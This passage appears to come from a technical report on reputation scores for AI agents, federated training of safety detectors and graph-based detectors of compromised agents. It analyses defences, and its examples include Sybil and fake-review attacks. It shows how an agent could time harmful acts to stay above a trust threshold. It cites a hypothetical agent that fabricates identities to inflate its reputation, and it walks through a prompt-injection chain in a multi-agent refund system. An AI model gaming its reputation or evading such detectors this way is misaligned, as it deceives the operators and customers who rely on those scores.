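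The comparison with credit scoring works better for the format of a score than for the evidence behind it. A lender can report whether a borrower repaid, a fairly clear outcome, and a bureau gets such reports from many lenders. The draft has no protocol for collecting reports from other agents, no concrete method for scoring behavioural history and no way to combine scores from several issuers. Credit bureaus also have procedures for correcting mistakes. Hood says the bureaus could bring these with them, but does not specify any for agents.

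The draft's own example shows what a recipient loses when it does not know the formula. The issuer publishes a score of 0.78 with these parts:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.95 |
| Attestation (technical evidence about how the agent ran) | 0.80 |
| Behavioural history | 0.70 |
| Compliance | 0.85 |
| Peer reputation | No value yet |

The mean of the four available parts is 0.825. The issuer could get 0.78 by giving behavioural history 52% of the weight and each of the other three 16%. It could also get 0.78 by weighting all five parts equally and counting the missing peer reputation as 0.6. A recipient cannot tell which rule the issuer used. If the agent started to misbehave and its behavioural history fell to 0.30, the score would fall to 0.57 with the heavier weight on behaviour, but only to 0.70 with equal weights.

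Hood allows issuers to keep the formula secret because it is their "intellectual property and competitive differentiator". Secrecy can also make a score harder to game, because an operator that knows the weights can work on whatever is easiest to improve. RNWY's *AI Agent Reputation*, however, argues that a secret score makes users depend on the platform's methods, data and incentives, including any business it does with the agents it scores. RNWY sells scores with published calculations, so it benefits from this argument, but the conflict of interest it describes is real. Hood also recommends that issuers publish a description of their algorithm and weights, which would leave little of the formula to protect.

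HOL's *HCS-25 AI Trust Score* takes the opposite approach. It is a draft method for publishing every input and weight so that anybody can recompute the score. Software modules called adapters convert evidence such as uptime, marketplace feedback and test results into values from 0 to 100, and the total is their weighted mean. In HOL's example, an agent has 99.7 for uptime, 73.1 for marketplace feedback, 92.3 and 85 for two checks on its outputs, and 86 for arithmetic, which has half the weight of the others:

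(99.7 + 73.1 + 92.3 + 85 + 0.5 × 86) / 4.5 = 87.4

This matches the published total. Publishing the formula also makes it easier for outsiders to find weaknesses in it. When an agent has no marketplace feedback, HOL computes the total from the remaining inputs. Without its feedback score of 73.1, the agent in the example would score 91.4, so it would do better with no customer feedback than with mediocre feedback.

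A recomputable score can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. One HCS-25 adapter takes feedback from public agent registries, where fake reviews are easy to post. Another relies on companies that verify agents' outputs, and HOL acknowledges that the adapter's value depends entirely on those companies' independence and methods. Publishing the weights and hiding some of the tests seems the best compromise. An issuer can keep the questions in a safety test secret, as Stone plans to do for SwarmScore, and still publish how much the test counts towards the score.

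### Combining reports from other agents

Reports from other agents pose a circular problem, because the recipient must first know whether to trust the reporters. The best-known solution, from *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003), gives every computer in a file-sharing network one trust value based on its upload history, to reduce downloads of fake files.

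In EigenTrust, agent i first subtracts its bad dealings with agent j from its good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides by the total for all the agents it has dealt with, so that its reports add up to 1. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's confidence that goes to j. The trust in j is:

tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a pⱼ

The sum weights each report by the trust in the agent that made it. The last term reserves a fraction a of all trust for pre-trusted peers, which are agents the designers chose in advance, and pⱼ is j's share of that fraction. Since each agent's trust depends on the other agents' trust, a computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores almost stop changing.

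Suppose a network has three agents, A, B and C, of which only A is pre-trusted, and a is 0.2. A gives 75% of its confidence to B and 25% to C, B gives all of its confidence to A, and C gives all of its confidence to B. The table shows what happens if B and C then collude.

| Reports | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| B and C vouch only for each other | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
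| B and C vouch only for each other, and A vouches for neither | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

B and C raise their combined trust from 0.49 to 0.80 by vouching only for each other. Without a pre-trusted agent, they would end up with all the trust, since it would flow from A to them and never return. But if A vouches for neither of them, they get none, however often they praise each other. When an agent vouches for nobody, EigenTrust uses the pre-trusted list in place of its reports, which here sends A's trust back to A. Pre-trusted agents therefore protect the network only if they, and the agents they vouch for, are careful about whom they recommend.

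Somebody also has to choose the pre-trusted peers, and those peers have much the same power as an issuer. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), another individual Internet-Draft, similarly gives a few well-known "seed nodes" a fixed trust score of 1.0 and works out how much trust can flow from them to everyone else.

EigenTrust values are also relative. They add up to 1, so the average in a network of 1,000 agents is 0.001, and B's 0.39 does not mean that B succeeds 39% of the time. An operator can use these values to choose between agents but not to check an agent against a fixed threshold such as 0.70.

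### Fake identities that vouch for one another

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by creating many fake identities. An agent with 2 good outcomes and 8 bad ones has a beta score of 3/12, or 0.25. If its operator registers 90 fake customers and each reports one success, the score rises to 93/102, or 0.91. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that does this without any instruction to cheat, because fake identities build a good reputation faster than good work does. The fake reports also outweigh warnings from real customers.

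To counter this, the framework traces every endorsement back to the person or organisation behind it and disregards endorsements that all lead to the same one. This requires verifying identities with a stronger check than proof that someone controls an internet domain. That proof is enough for Tier 1 in Hood's draft, but it does not show that two domains have different owners.

A ranking can also give less weight to activity that is easy to fake. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a group of 5 to 10 fake agents that mostly called one another. A ranking based only on how often other agents used an agent gave the group the most influence, while a ranking that also considered competence, speed, cost and risk gave it much less. But the simulation made the fake agents slightly slower and riskier than average, which lowered their scores in the second ranking. A real attacker could avoid this disadvantage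 by giving all of its fake agents the same capable model.

*AgentValve* (2026), a proposed system for authorising payments, assumes that fake identities will exist and limits what they can gain. Agents extend capacity to one another, which works much like a credit limit. An attacker can create any number of identities and have them extend capacity to one another, but this does not increase what honest agents extend to the group. If honest agents have extended $50 to the attacker, its hundred fake identities share that $50. A global reputation score sets no such limit, so a buyer that sees a score of 0.95 may risk $5 or $5 million.

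### Manipulation in live registries

The best evidence on how common such manipulation is comes from Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for public agent registries on blockchains. Its identity registry gives every agent a number, and its reputation registry stores feedback. The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on the blockchains BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and feedback record on the three chains up to 13 May.

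To find fake reviewers, they traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged groups of wallets that led back to the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
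| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money does not prove that one person controls the wallets, because customers of the same exchange, or users of a platform that sets up wallets for them, could also share a funder. The method would also miss an attacker who funded each wallet from a different source. But the behaviour of the largest groups supports the suspicion of common control, since their members worked through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores and labels. One reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

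Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. The drop could reflect attacks on rivals, or automated reviews of 70 to 80 points lowering the scores of agents that real users rated more highly.

Changing a score takes little effort because the registry's built-in summary is a simple mean. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, raising the mean to a threshold τ takes n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 85 needs five more to reach 90. For labels that use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each chain needed only one such rating. The registry also accepts values far outside this scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and a single record of about −155,000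 would have lowered that mean to zero.

The ERC-8004 specification warns that an unfiltered mean is vulnerable to Sybil attacks and leaves users or other services to choose which reviewers to count. According to Xiong and colleagues, the services that were supposed to judge reviewers did not yet exist. Little money was at stake, since the median agent on Base whose payments they could identify had received $0.70. The researchers did not examine whether manipulation had caused losses. The study is good evidence that open registries attract fake feedback, but not that the feedback fooled many buyers.

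Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, limiting the range of values, capping the influence of each source of funds and requiring proof that an interaction took place. They did not test these changes, and some would be easy to get around. A median stops one absurd rating from ruining a score, but a group that supplies more than half of an agent's ratings controls the median. An operator can produce a genuine proof of payment by paying its own agent from a second wallet, for little more than the transaction fee. The recommendation to make influence more expensive as the stakes rise is more promising, for example through a deposit that a reviewer loses if a dispute shows the review to be false.

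### Misconduct by agents with good records

An agent can also earn a good score honestly and then misuse it. Suppose a recipient accepts agents with a score of at least 0.70, and the issuer uses a moving average with a weight of 0.1 on the newest outcome. An agent at 0.95 falls to 0.86 after one harmful act, 0.77 after two and 0.69 after three. The recipient would have accepted the agent for all three acts, since its score was still 0.77 before the third. One success then raises the score to 0.72, and after 18 in total it is back at 0.95.

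An agent that knows the rule can commit one harmful act in every four tasks indefinitely. If it does the other three properly, its score settles into a cycle between 0.71 and 0.79 and never falls below the threshold.

Severity penalties make the score fall faster. The table shows what happens to the agent at 0.95 after a single harmful act.

| The act counts as | Score afterwards | Successes to get back to 0.70 | Successes to regain 0.95 |
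|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 0.86 | None needed | 11 |
| 5 failures | 0.56 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 failures | 0.33 | 8 | 25 |

With the heaviest penalty, the recipient blocks the agent after its first harmful act, but eight easy successes are enough to unblock it because the penalty does not change how quickly older results lose weight in the moving average. An issuer could give successes less weight after a serious incident. With a weight of 0.01, the agent would need 80 successes to get back to 0.70. The issuer could also suspend the agent until a person has investigated, which is safer when the harm is severe. All of these measures depend on somebody noticing and reporting the harmful act.

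Building a record on easy tasks has a similar effect. An agent that completes 98 jobs worth $1 each has a beta score of 0.99. If it then steals the advance on a $5,000 job, its score falls only to 0.98. Scores that depend on the task, like those Feng and colleagues tested, would help if the easy jobs were of a different kind from the expensive one. They would help less if the jobs differed only in value, because approving a $1 refund looks much the same as approving a $5,000 one.

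The issuer could weight each outcome by the money involved, but the score would drop close to zero only after the money was stolen. A buyer can protect itself better by limiting its advance to roughly what the agent has already handled for independent customers, which in this case would be $98. But honest agents would then take longer to get large jobs.

### False complaints

A competitor can use the same methods to lower a score. Even if a registry only accepts ratings from 0 to 100, four false ratings of zero would bring an agent with ten ratings averaging 95 below 70. Severity penalties make this worse, since one false report of a serious breach could cut an honest agent's score from 0.95 to 0.33. An issuer that penalises serious incidents heavily therefore needs better evidence for them, such as a trace signed by both sides.

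EigenTrust is largely immune to false complaints because it counts negative balances as zero. A complainant can withhold its own support but can't subtract what others have given. However, true complaints have no more effect than false ones. If an agent cheats a hundred customers, they each give it the same score as an agent they have never dealt with. This may be acceptable when an agent is choosing where to download a file, but it is a poor basis for deciding who may handle payments, where a few well-documented complaints should matter a lot.

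In TrustChain, both parties to an interaction create a record of it, and each record refers to the other. A competitor that never dealt with an agent could not produce the agent's record. But if agents create their records only after the work is done, an agent that expects a complaint could refuse to create one. ERC-8004 lets anyone attach a response to feedback, so the accused agent can explain, but the original rating stays in the average.

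RNWY suggests looking for patterns, such as many complaints from new wallets, and giving more weight to reporters with a long and varied history. This catches careless attackers, but a patient one can create wallets a year in advance. The weighting would also make reports from genuine new customers count for less.

### New identities and new owners

Hood recommends a score between 0.40 and 0.60 for new agents, so an agent that has fallen to 0.33 would gain from registering again under a new name. Requiring a deposit at registration would discourage this. A deposit is fairer to newcomers than a low starting score because honest operators eventually get their money back, but it favours wealthier operators.

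Linking the record to the operator would make a fresh start harder still, but the issuer would have to know that the new agent belongs to the same operator as the old one, even if the operator has set up a new company. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) lists a verifiable link between the user, the code and the party responsible for them as a problem existing work has not fully solved.

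Someone can buy a trusted agent instead of building a record. In ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. A sale clears the agent's payment address, but feedback is tied to the agent's number, which stays the same. A transfer isn't suspicious in itself. Xiong and colleagues found that one account, which they associate with a platform called Nookplot, had registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

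RNWY uses a non-transferable identity token to prevent sales, but the owner can still hand over the private key that controls it or sell the whole company. It would be more useful to show when control changed and give earlier evidence less weight, as an issuer should also do when an operator replaces an agent's model. The issuer wouldn't know about a secret sale, so it also has to watch for sudden changes in behaviour.

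### A compromised issuer

Every protection so far depends on an honest issuer. Someone who steals an issuer's signing key can give any score to any agent under its authority, and the score will pass all four of Hood's checks. The age limits do not help because the thief can sign the current time. Replacing the key is not enough because, under Hood's rules, recipients keep accepting recent scores signed with the old key unless the issuer explicitly revokes that key.

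Hood acknowledges that the protocol cannot prevent this and suggests that recipients consult several independent issuers. If two issuers give an agent 0.30 and 0.35 and a compromised one gives it 0.99, the mean is 0.55 but the median is 0.35. Consulting several issuers works only if they have separate evidence, because issuers that take their feedback from the same registry will repeat the same mistake.

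Hood also suggests entering every score in a public log. Other organisations could then see that an agent's score had jumped from 0.30 to 0.99 overnight and ask why, though the log would not prevent false scores. It would also keep a permanent public record of how each agent's score changed.

### What scores and reports disclose

A frequently updated score can disclose individual events. If an issuer publishes that it uses a moving average with a weight of 0.1, and an agent's score drops from 0.95 to 0.86, anyone can work out that the agent has failed once. With enough decimal places, an observer could reconstruct every success and failure, and so learn how much work the agent does. Publishing the parts of a score reveals more, since a sudden fall in the compliance score suggests that the agent broke a rule. Issuers can disclose less by rounding scores and updating them in batches, but neither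 protection will apply for a recipient that wants a score less than 30 seconds old.

Feedback discloses more, because an ERC-8004 record shows the reviewer's wallet, the agent, the rating and its labels. An attached file can add the time, the tool or skill the reviewer used and a reference to the payment. If someone can link the wallets to companies, a competitor can see who an operator's customers are, what they buy and how often they come back. Some agents' records also contain revenue figures, and Xiong and colleagues found 730 records on Base with revenues above 100, most likely in dollars. If a reviewer revokes its feedback, the registry marks the record as revoked but doesn't delete it.

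Avoiding these disclosures conflicts with the best defence against fake reviews, which is proof of payment. The proof makes a review more credible because it points to a specific transaction, but the customer may want to hide that transaction. Some real customers will therefore leave no public evidence. A contributor to the forum thread *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* suggests that the sparse records on the blockchain may be traces of much richer private activity. If so, some of the feedback without proof comes from real customers.

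*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping the records private and publishing short codes computed from them. Agents sign their records and send them to a regulator, which groups them into batches of 128. A cryptographic function turns each batch into one code, called a Merkle root, which the regulator puts on a blockchain along with brief outcomes, such as a decision in a dispute. If a record is later changed, it will no longer match the code. Private reputation details and evidence from disputes stay in a separate space that only authorised bodies can read.

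The fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a record since the regulator published the code, but it cannot show that the record was true. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for signatures. The regulator also receives the raw records, including prompts, responses and tool calls. This arrangement would protect operators from their competitors, but many operators' contracts with customers would prevent them from handing over these records.

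## What an organisation shares in federated training and what it keeps

Federated training avoids collecting traces in one place, but each operator still has to share something in every round. Kale's Internet-Draft on multi-tenant agent systems describes what operators share in a round and who receives it. The proposal is at version 02 (July 2026), and Kale reports no test of it.

### One training round

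Kale divides the server's work between two parties. A coordinator sets up the training, chooses the participants and distributes the model, and an aggregation service combines the updates. Other components track total privacy loss, store model versions and log events. One company may run all of these components, but it can then see all the information they handle.

The coordinator first writes a task configuration, which fixes the model, the type of update, the privacy protections and the conditions for release. In Kale's example, the task is to improve a model that ranks tools for agents, using each operator's own labels for how tasks turned out. Training lasts at most 100 rounds, each with at least 25 participants. Every operator can inspect the configuration and must refuse to take part if a required field is missing or a setting conflicts with its own policy. Kale's example omits one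 required field, the retention period for saved copies of the model, so an operator that followed this rule strictly would have to refuse.

The coordinator then chooses the cohort, so it knows which operators take part. Kale's privacy calculation assumes the coordinator picks 25 of 250 eligible operators each round. Since 25 is also the minimum, a single dropout would stop the round. If each operator had a 2% chance of dropping out, about 40% of rounds would fail, so the coordinator would need to invite more than 25 operators.

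The chosen operators check the coordinator's identity and receive the current model. Each operator trains the model on its own traces, and if the training runs on the operator's own machines, nobody else sees the traces or labels. Kale recommends removing fields the task does not need, and leaving out tool outputs and retrieved documents unless a policy explicitly allows their use. A tool-ranking model can probably do without these outputs and documents, but a prompt injection detector needs them because attackers hide instructions to the agent in that text.

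Next, the operator clips its update, shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, an update of (3, 4), which has a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping keeps the update's direction but limits how far any one operator can move the model. In Kale's example, each operator also adds a share of random noise to protect its data.

The operator then submits the update with a signature, a pseudonym and identifiers for the task, round and model version, which stop anyone from reusing an old update in a later round. Without further protection, the aggregation service sees each operator's update. Kale recommends secure aggregation between organisations, so that the service learns only the total. The service then can't inspect an update to check that the operator clipped it, so it has to rely on the operator's claim or require a cryptographic proof that the update is within the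 limit.

The aggregation service passes the total to the coordinator. An operator normally cannot tell whether the service included its update or dropped another operator's. As an optional remedy, Kale has the service publish signed commitments to the list of accepted participants and to the total, which operators can compare with the model they receive later. The privacy accountant adds the round's privacy loss to a running tally. To do this, it needs settings such as the cohort size and noise level, but no traces or individual updates. Training stops when the privacy budget runs out, unless someone reauthorises the task.

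Finally, the coordinator decides whether the total may change the model, and the registry records the new version. The final model must pass privacy, security and policy checks before release, but operators in the next cohort receive the new version earlier because they need it for training. If a tenth of the operators take part in each round, almost every operator would receive at least one intermediate version over 100 rounds. An operator chosen twice in a row could also subtract the first version from the second to find the combined update.

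### What leaves the operator

The table covers Kale's round and some common variations on it.

| Artefact | Leaves the operator | Who can see it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw traces | No | The operator | Local training |
| Text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) | Not normally, but some designs pool them | The operator, or whoever holds the pool | Giving a detector text in a form it can use |
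| Labels | Not normally | The operator | Marking which examples were unsafe or successful |
| Gradients or parameters | Yes, after clipping | The aggregation service, or nobody else individually under secure aggregation | Changing the shared model |
| LoRA adapters | Yes, in place of full parameters | As above, and other participants under some methods | Changing a large model at lower cost |
| Example counts | If the server weights updates by them | The server, or only their total under secure aggregation | Giving larger datasets more influence |
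| Validation scores | Often | The coordinator, and others if it publishes them | Checking whether the model has improved |
| Round metadata | Yes | The coordinator, the aggregation service and people with access to the log | Matching updates to rounds and keeping accounts |
| Released model | It comes back to the operator | Every participant, and any customers who get it | Doing the job it was trained for |

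The promise that "raw data stays local" covers only the first row. It doesn't specify who sees the other eight, several of which carry information about the traces. Outsiders can sometimes recover text from embeddings, or training examples from updates. The promise also applies only to training. An operator whose agents use another company's language model already sends that company the agents' prompts, and an operator that uses an outside embedding service sends it the original text.

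Example counts can show how busy an operator is or, if it counts only unsafe examples, how often attackers target it. They are missing from Kale's list of update metadata, although ordinary federated averaging needs them. Secure aggregation can hide the individual counts. In the earlier example, operators with 100, 300 and 600 examples proposed changes of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 to one weight. Each could multiply its change by its count and submit the result together with the count. The service would learn only the totals, 80 and 1,000, and divide them to get the correct change of 0.08.

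Validation scores need similar care, even when averaged. Suppose the coordinator reports an average detection score of 0.900 for 25 operators, then 0.915 without one of them. If the other scores have not changed, the missing operator scored 25 × 0.900 − 24 × 0.915, or 0.54. An attacker would learn whose agents the detector protects badly. Kale advises against publishing results for each round when they allow this kind of subtraction.

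An operator that leaves the federation can delete its traces and have the server delete its updates, but those updates still influence the models already released. Removing that influence completely requires retraining from a version that predates the operator's first contribution. If a tenth of the operators take part in each round, an operator first contributes in round 10 on average, so retraining would repeat about 90 of the 100 rounds. It would also use up more of the other operators' privacy budget. Kale lists options that need less computation, such as adjusting the model to reduce the operator's influence, or a contract stating that contributions to released models are permanent. Operators should know which option applies before they join.

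### LoRA adapters

A small detector can send all of its weights in each round. If the shared model is a large language model, with billions of weights, this is rarely practical, so participants usually train and send a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original matrix of weights, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

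B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. The rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, full training changes 1,048,576 numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 8 × 1,024 numbers in each factor, or 16,384 in total, 1/64 as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. According to *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024), LoRA trains less than 1% of a model's parameters and performs about as well as full training on many tasks.

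The saving creates a problem for federated averaging, because the model uses the product of the factors. Suppose each factor is a single number. One operator has factors 1 and 2, with a product of 2, and another has 3 and 4, with a product of 12. The mean of the products is 7, which is the change the server should make. But if the server averages each factor separately, it gets 2 and 3, whose product is 6.

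For two operators with equal weight, the error is (b₁ − b₂)(a₁ − a₂) / 4, which here is 1. It can be much worse than in this example. If one operator has the factors 1 and 1 and the other has −1 and −1, both updates would raise the weight by 1, but averaging the factors gives 0 and 0, so the weight doesn't change.

In this formula, the error is zero if the operators have the same value for either factor, and it grows as their values for both factors diverge. Sun and colleagues expect the values to diverge when participants train for longer between rounds or hold skewed data. Agent operators are likely to have skewed data because they use different tools and serve different customers.

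### Two ways to average adapters correctly

The first of the two repairs Kale names is to freeze one factor and train only the other. Sun and colleagues set A to the same random values for everyone and let participants change only B. Averaging B then gives the same result as averaging the products. If A is frozen at 2 and two participants choose 1 and 3 for B, the products are 2 and 6, which average 4, and multiplying A by the average B also gives 2 × 2 = 4. Participants send half as much when the two factors are the same size. Freezing also stops the noise added to one factor from multiplying the noise added to the other. But the adapter can only learn changes that fit the random A.

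The second repair is to combine the products rather than the factors. *FLoRA* (2024) does this by stacking the adapters, with the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of one another. Multiplying the two stacks gives the exact sum of the products. In the single-number example, the stacks (1, 3) and (2, 4) give 1 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, and half of this is the correct average, 7. Operators still send factors because each product is as large as the original matrix, and sending it would lose LoRA's reduction in data sent. Stacking also works when operators choose different ranks, for example because some have less computing power.

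But with 25 participants and rank-8 adapters, the stack has a rank of 200 and contains 409,600 numbers for the matrix above, 25 times as many as one adapter. If participants continued training the stack, its rank would multiply again every round, as *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) points out. After the second round it would be 5,000, far more than the matrix's 1,024 rows. The server therefore has to compress the stack or add it to the original weights before the next round.

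Stacking also weakens privacy, which matters more for Kale's design. The stack contains each operator's factors separately, so the server and every participant that receives the stack can see them. This defeats secure aggregation, which reveals only a sum. In the example, Kale asks for both secure aggregation and a method that can handle different ranks, but does not explain how to combine them. Freezing one factor works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the B matrices.

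In *CFLoRA*, Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct averaging improves the result. They divided benchmark data unevenly among 25 simulated participants, 10 of which took part in each round, and trained RoBERTa, a small 125-million-parameter language model, on language-understanding tasks. When all participants used the same rank, separate averaging reached an average accuracy of 76.7%, and none of the four existing exact methods did better. Stacking reached 76.0%. When the ranks differed, separate averaging fell to 67.2%, compared with 72.4% for freezing one factor and 75.5% for stacking.

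Separate averaging therefore does introduce an error, but the error does not always make the model worse. An existing fix may be unnecessary if all operators use the same rank, but is well worth using if they don't. The experiment used a small model and no agent traces, so the figures may not apply to a detector based on a much larger model.

Ma and colleagues propose a third method. Each column of B has a matching row of A, and in every round the server chooses one of the two for all participants to train while the other stays frozen. Both factors can change over many rounds, but the averages are exact in each round. The method reached 79.7% with equal ranks and 79.6% with different ones. It worked best when the server chose the column of B 90% of the time. The server needs only sums, so the method should also work with secure aggregation, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

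An operator can also keep part of its adapter local. According to *FedLoVA* (2026), FedSA-LoRA trains both factors but shares only A, which appears to capture general knowledge, while each participant keeps its own B local. This suits operators whose agents do different work. A new operator would have to train its own B before using the released A, because A alone is not a complete detector.

### Sharing attack indicators

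Operators can also warn one another without training a model. The simplest way is to share a list of attack indicators, which are signs of a known attack, such as a web address, the name of a malicious software package or the exact text of an injected instruction. One operator's observation is enough to add an entry, and others can use it within minutes. People can see why the list blocked something, and a wrong entry is easy to remove. The credentials and account names that Hugging Face and OpenAI compared in July 2026 served the same purpose, although the companies exchanged them privately.

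An indicator matches only the specific web address or wording it lists, so an attacker who registers a new address or rewords an instruction will evade the list until somebody adds another entry. A detector trained on many injected instructions is more likely to recognise a new wording, but it will also sometimes flag harmless text.

Indicators can expose private data too. Operators often share a hash, a short code computed from the original, so that others can check for a match without seeing the original. This works well for a long random access token but not for a customer's email address, because anyone can hash millions of likely addresses and compare the results. Hashing also limits matching to exact copies of a text, since changing one character produces a completely different code.

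### Pooling statistics about behaviour

Organisations can also share statistics. Sato (2026), in *The Federated Agent Intelligence Protocol (FAIP) for Agentic AI Systems*, proposes that operators pool figures on which actions their agents attempted, how confident the agents were, whether a policy permitted the actions and whether the agents reached their goals. FAIP is an individual Internet-Draft, and its September 2026 version leaves the query interface, the network design and the exact aggregation methods to later documents.

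Sato illustrates what the protocol could provide with invented figures for agents that handle suspended travel bookings. Agents that relied on weather data and declared a confidence between 0.75 and 0.85 got permission to act 83% of the time. Agents that relied only on the booking record and declared a confidence above 0.90 got permission 61% of the time. An agent that consulted these figures could check the weather before acting. The protocol could also show an operator how its agents' trust scores compare with those of other operators, or raise an alert when many operators' agents are suddenly refused more often for the same kind of action.

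Sato stresses that this is not federated learning, because it doesn't change any model's weights. Session records stay with the operators, who each compute their own statistics. An operator may release a statistic only if it comes from at least 50 sessions, each with a different agent. No operator may supply more than 1/50 of a published result.

Under these limits, each published figure requires data from at least 2,500 agents. Each operator can supply at most a fiftieth of a result, so every result needs at least 50 operators, and each operator needs 50 different agents that attempted the same kind of action in the same situation. Large travel companies might manage this for common actions. A new attack that had reached only three operators would not appear in the statistics, even though an early warning would be most useful then.

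A minimum group size does not guarantee privacy. If all 50 sessions behind a figure ended in a refusal, anyone who knows an agent was in the group learns that its request was refused. Sato therefore also requires differential privacy for the benchmarks and alerts, but leaves the amount of noise to a later document.

The statistics depend on which sessions operators report and whether they report them accurately. Operators decide at the start of each session whether it may contribute and cannot change this afterwards, so they can't exclude a session because it went badly. But the default is not to contribute, and an operator could enrol only its most reliable agents. Sato also wants each operator to prove that every contribution refers to a real entry in its log, without disclosing the entry. Because the auditor does not see the entry's contents, an operator could still cite a genuine entry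 that records a refusal and report it as a permission. The proposed aggregation method would check that a contribution has the right form, but not that it is true.

Pooled statistics cover only what somebody chose to measure in advance, even when every operator reports honestly. They can show that refusals for one type of action have doubled, but not which sentence in a document misled the agents. A federated detector can learn a combination of signs that nobody thought to count, but it needs far more information from each operator, because an update may contain millions of numbers and each operator sends many updates. Sharing a few counts is therefore safer when they would answer the question.

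### When one operator has all the data

An operator that holds all the relevant traces and may lawfully use them for training has no need to federate. It can train on the whole collection without averaging adapters. Its engineers can also read the examples, correct wrong labels and delete suspicious records, which a federated server cannot do because it never sees the records. Yu and colleagues use training on pooled traces as the standard that their federated detector tries to match. An operator can also study its own agents' refusals without FAIP, and Sato's draft treats this as a separate, internal kind of analysis.

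The case is less clear for a company whose platform hosts many operators' agents. The company may be able to read all of their traces but have no right to combine them. Federated training could help it keep each operator's data separate. But if the "local" training runs on the company's own servers and the company can read the data there, federation does not hide the data from it. Operators that want to hide their data from the company have to train on machines they control, or on hardware that prevents the company from reading the data.

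## Detectors of unsafe agents trained across organisations

FGLGuard, the federated detector that Yu and colleagues built at the University of California, Los Angeles, scores each agent in a group by what it writes and who writes to it. It is based largely on G-Safeguard, an earlier detector trained on pooled data.

### How a group of agents becomes a graph

Suppose an operator handles refunds with three agents. One reads customers' emails, one plans what to do, and one makes payments. An email contains a hidden instruction to send money to a thief's account. The email agent passes the instruction on, the planner turns it into an ordinary-looking payment request, and the payment agent sees only that request. A filter that checks the payment agent's messages one at a time may find nothing wrong, because the hidden instruction entered through the email agent.

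A graph keeps track of these connections. Each agent is a node, and an edge runs from one agent to another if the first sends messages to the second. After every round of conversation, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, turn the text into embeddings. Each node gets an embedding of what its agent has written, and each edge gets one that sums up the messages sent along it. A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers with information from the agents that write to it:

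new hᵢ = COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) for every sender j})

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers for agent i, and eᵢⱼ is the embedding of the messages it received from agent j. The function ψ combines each sender's numbers with its messages, AGGR merges the results from all senders, and COMB adds them to what the network already knows about agent i. After one update, the payer's numbers contain information about the planner. After two, they also contain information about the reader. Finally, a learned function f reduces the list to one number, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a probability:

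risk of agent i = σ(f(hᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If f gives 2, the risk is 0.88, and if it gives −2, the risk is 0.12.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on simulated groups in which they had chosen the attackers, so they knew the correct label for each node. When G-Safeguard flags an agent, it cuts the agent's outgoing edges so that the others stop receiving its messages. A detector trained on groups of eight agents also worked in larger groups. With 65 agents, the share that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers after three rounds fell from 50.8% to 11.5%.

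G-Safeguard did not always help. When attackers used tools to mislead groups of agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it in all four arrangements that Wang and colleagues tried. In a chain, for example, the share of agents that misbehaved rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. G-Safeguard also acts only after an attacker has compromised an agent, so it can limit the spread of an attack but cannot recover a payment made in the first round.

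### How operators train FGLGuard

An automated judge labels FGLGuard's training data by reading the full record of each episode (one task from start to finish) and deciding whether it was safe. The judge doesn't identify the agent at fault, so every agent in the episode gets the same label. If the three refund agents send money to a thief, all three are labelled unsafe, and so would a fourth agent that only formatted the receipt. Labelling only the agent that gave the final answer barely changed the AUROC (0.705 instead of 0.708).

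The detector is therefore better at recognising unsafe episodes than unsafe agents. An issuer that lowered the trust score of every agent the detector flagged would penalise many that had done nothing unsafe.

The judge also makes mistakes. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 relabel samples of 100 episodes and measured its agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.38 and 0.43. The guards ranked in the same order under GPT-5's labels, but a federation in which everyone uses the same judge will spread that judge's mistakes to every participant.

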